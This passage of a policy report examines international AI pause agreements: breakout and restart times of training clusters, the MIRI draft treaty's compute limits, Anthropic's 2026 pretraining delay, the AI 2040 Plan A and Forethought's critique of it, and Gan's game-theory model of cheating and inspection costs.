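Proposals for AI agreements have begun to address the same tradeoff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement that is easier to break suddenly can still be more stable if the first country to break it cannot build a large lead. In the test's terms, a long *a* can make up for a short *r*.

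*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, chips or chip production. It warns that these times may be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. Dismantling would increase r, and automated research would reduce a. If every country dismantled equally, the extra restart time would protect them only if they could detect a rival rebuilding and stop it without rebuilding first.

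## Holding an AI training cluster in standby

A ban on training would cost the owner of a training cluster much less than closure cost the owners of idle reactors, because the chips that train a model can also run finished models for paying users (inference). The owner of a reactor that stops producing power has nothing else to sell. The cluster could also stay powered and staffed during the ban, ready to train again at once.

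### Five states of a cluster during a training ban

The table below gives estimates for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the estimates are based on twice that to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The assumed power use is a quarter of full power for an idle cluster, and 3 per cent for one with only its cooling and humidity control running. The assumed electricity price is $60 per megawatt-hour, the same as for the chip factory. The restart times are rough judgements, except for the time to build a new data centre.

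| State | Power | Electricity per year | Time until training can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Up to 140 MW | $74m, covered by income | Hours or days, or weeks if the network needs rewiring |
| Powered but idle | 35 MW | $18m | Days |
| Switched off, cooling preserved | 4 MW | $2m | Weeks |
| Sealed or moved under inspection | 4 MW or less | $2m or less, plus the inspectors | Weeks or months |
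| Destroyed | None | None | 4 to 12 months for a new data centre, if chips are available |

A cluster that serves users needs little preparation before it trains again. Its operators already know which chips work, and they mainly have to load different software and data. Inspectors could slow a restart by limiting how fast the chips exchange data, because training requires much faster exchange than inference does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests connecting the chips with slower cables that allow inference but not training. The owner would then have to rewire the cluster before a large training run, and inspectors on the site would almost certainly notice. This safeguard depends on the training methods used in 2025, so better methods could weaken it.

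An owner who could not use the chips at all would save about $16m a year by switching off the invented cluster. If the cluster then took two weeks longer to return to work, and the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the delay would cost $67m. By the break-even rule, leaving the chips on is cheaper for any halt shorter than about four years. An owner who knew the end date could switch them off and avoid the delay by starting the checks two weeks early.

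Those checks matter because one faulty part can stop a whole training run. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 chips in constant use stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. After a long shutdown, engineers would have to retest every chip and connection and check the cooling system for leaks. During the shutdown, the pipes in liquid-cooled clusters would also need wet or dry lay-up.

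AI chips also lose value whether they are on or off. They typically stay in use for only a few years, and a cluster with $3.1bn of chips that last five years loses about $625m of value a year. Researchers who specialise in training might leave during a long halt. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A developer that leases its cluster would normally still owe rent, which is another reason to keep serving users.

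Inspectors can confirm that a cluster is off more easily than they can confirm what a running cluster is doing. At 4 megawatts, the hypothetical cluster could run at most about 3,000 of its chips at full power, even with no cooling for the rest. When idle, it draws 35 megawatts, which would be enough to run 25,000 chips at full power with the others switched off. A power meter alone therefore cannot distinguish an idle cluster from one secretly training on a quarter of its chips.

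Destroying the chips would add the most to the restart time, but how much depends on whether the owner can buy new ones. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one with a capacity of a gigawatt should take 12 months, according to figures Finke (2026) cites in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If governments also dismantled the factories and suppliers that produce AI chips, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it had lost.

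### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

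Most of Anthropic's other work continued. Its existing models stayed available, and the delay applied to pretraining, not to all research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). The company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, inference and related teams to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones.

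*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A six-week delay may therefore erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor. It probably slows AI development as a whole much less, because other companies do not have to delay and Anthropic's other research continues.

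The restart should also be easy, because Anthropic kept its staff and clusters and it alone decides when its standards are met. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. No other company or government has to approve the restart, so the delay tests little of what an international pause would need.

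### Limits on training under the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training but lets existing models keep running. The agreement measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations used.

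| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

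Owners would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay privately owned and where they are. Inspectors would monitor them with cameras and sensors, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

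The limit of 16 chips is based on how long a secret training run would take. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper limit. At the same speed per chip, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 would pass that limit in less than three hours and take about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors at a large cluster would therefore have only hours to prevent a breach of the limit, but could have months to stop a very large run before it finished.

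Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the chips in place may make the breakout time too short. They still prefer monitoring the chips to destroying them, because they think inspectors can track them and because destroying them would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI systems. They cite an estimate that chips that securely report their own use would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

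It would also depend on limiting research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 27 times as many. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips. This ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a new training method may exist only in a researcher's notes.

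### Setting a pause by breakout time

Governments could instead set the limits of a pause by breakout time, as negotiators did in 2015 to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. They would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to build a dangerous system starting from the permitted models and chips, then adjust the limits to keep that time above a target.

One version of this idea sets a target breakout time of two to three years, so that even if the estimate is badly wrong, at least one year should remain. Governments could meet the target in different ways, since a pause that permits a stronger model but few chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. If somebody published a more efficient training method, governments could respond by reducing the number of chips or deleting the strongest permitted models.

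The approach deals directly with what makes a halt safe for the other parties, but it needs a number that nobody can yet measure well. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and each kilogram takes a similar amount of work to produce. Better AI models, by contrast, speed up research on their successors, so the last stage before a dangerous system may be the quickest. Meeting the target could also require governments to delete models already in use. Developers would resist deletion more strongly than a ban on training new models, and it would do nothing about models already released for anyone to download.

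### Deciding when a pause ends

The owner of a closed American reactor knows which agency can approve a restart. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has asked who would judge whether the United States and China had met the standard for ending an AI pause. In questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, he also asked what measure the two countries would use and what would happen if only one of them thought they had met it.

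The MIRI draft sets out a clear procedure for lifting the limits but does not settle what standard must be met. Possible conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The governing council, initially just the United States and China, acts by consensus. If one thinks training is safe and the other disagrees, the limits stay, and the halt could last for decades.

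Finke's proposal has the opposite default. Finke examined eight international agreements or groups of agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions that would end the whole agreement once its goal was met. Finke suggests that an AI agreement should run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for raising the training limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, the agreement would expire unless they decided to extend it by two years.

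A fixed term is easy to verify, but it could end before the danger has passed. Developers who expected no renewal could also spend the last months preparing to train. Because the clusters would already be serving users, much of that preparation would be legal and hard to distinguish from normal business. A restart date helps CERN because it allows early preparation, but under an AI agreement, early preparation would shorten the breakout time while the ban was still in force.

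Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest data centre construction on record, so that if a country outside the agreement started to build a large data centre, the members would be free to train again by the time it was finished. For the other members, the notice in effect adds four months to the withdrawing country's restart time, as long as that country waits until the notice has expired. Finke thinks the clause would be unnecessary if no country outside the agreement could realistically catch up.

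A pause by two countries might lead investors to fund data centres elsewhere and researchers to move there. Ball also asks whether governments would then need capital controls or have to revoke passports, as autocratic governments do. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by seeking to include nearly every country and banning AI chip sales to the rest. It only partly answers Ball's concern, because governments would still interview researchers and track where they work.

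### Plan A and the chips that accumulate during a pause

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, published a more detailed proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Training takes place only in clusters that inspectors audit. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved the alignment problem by 2040.

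Plan A holds back software progress but lets countries keep adding chips. More chips would let developers use safer methods that need more computing power, such as using larger models whose reasoning people can read. The extra chips would also make a broken agreement more dangerous, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues.

The worry is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that capability rises far faster than people can follow. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought's calculation then runs as follows:

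- A deal that broke down in 2033, with 100 times the computing power, would allow an explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. One that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.
- A deal that broke down in 2040, with 10,000 times as much, would allow one about 600 times as fast. It would be over in less than a day.

At those speeds, even daily inspections could come too late. The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate, which nobody can test in advance. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the intelligence explosion of 2040 would be 16 times as fast and last about three weeks. Forethought also accepts that the extra danger matters less to people who already think an intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in disaster.

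Plan A proposes that the United States and China each build their new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. The American ones would be in Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other country. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the new clusters and fall back on smaller reserves that match the balance before the deal.

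Forethought doubts that a government would carry this out. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to give up its own new clusters, at huge cost, and would end up further behind. In 2040 China would have somewhat more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves. Presidents and public opinion might also have changed since the deal. Schelling's buyer had committed themselves in advance with an enforceable bet, but the governments in Plan A could still decide not to act.

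Forethought therefore leans towards limiting the growth of chips first and allowing slow progress in software. Its best argument is that governments that start with few chips can add more later, but would find it very hard to destroy enormous clusters once they had built them. The main drawback, Forethought accepts, is that adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving the software. New software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

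### Gan's model of an agreement with a clock

The economist Li Gan has modeled how growing computing power could undermine a pause even if both sides kept their promises. In the model, one country leads in AI and another follows six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time is:

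catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the time the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause, and both comply. The gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has from the first day and the less time it needs to catch up. The leader has at most that long to respond.

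The agreement also has to be worth keeping. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and that the other country then restarts, which returns both to the race. Cheating does not pay if:

1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

This holds when *q* is at least 32 per cent. The shorter the response window, the more intensively inspectors must work to reach that figure. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for inspections. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

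| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff from complying, after the cost of inspections | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them.

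Cheaper monitoring has a large effect on that date, and so do several of the other inputs.

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
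| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

The restart times in the table matter when choosing how to store a cluster. A leader whose chips were serving users could respond within days, while sealed chips might take two months to return to training and shorten the agreement by eight months. But the follower in Gan's model starts its secret programme at full speed, so the model doesn't include any benefit from slowing the country that cheats. If sealing the chips delayed both countries equally, the two effects would cancel, as in the restart-time test.

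Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the price of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused rival. The last assumption is doubtful even within the model, because if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the leader would still be the first to surpass the best human experts, in month 39.6.

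In the model, inspectors can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. When they do just enough to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Governments that feared a catastrophe would probably want much better odds, which would cost more and end the agreement sooner.

The shrinking catch-up time is a more robust finding than any of the dates, because it follows from adding chips while the models stay frozen. Gan's results do not cover an agreement that stopped the growth of computing power as well as training, but under such an agreement the follower's catch-up time would no longer fall from month to month. The MIRI draft would let its council cap the yearly production of AI chips for this reason, while still allowing owners to replace old ones.
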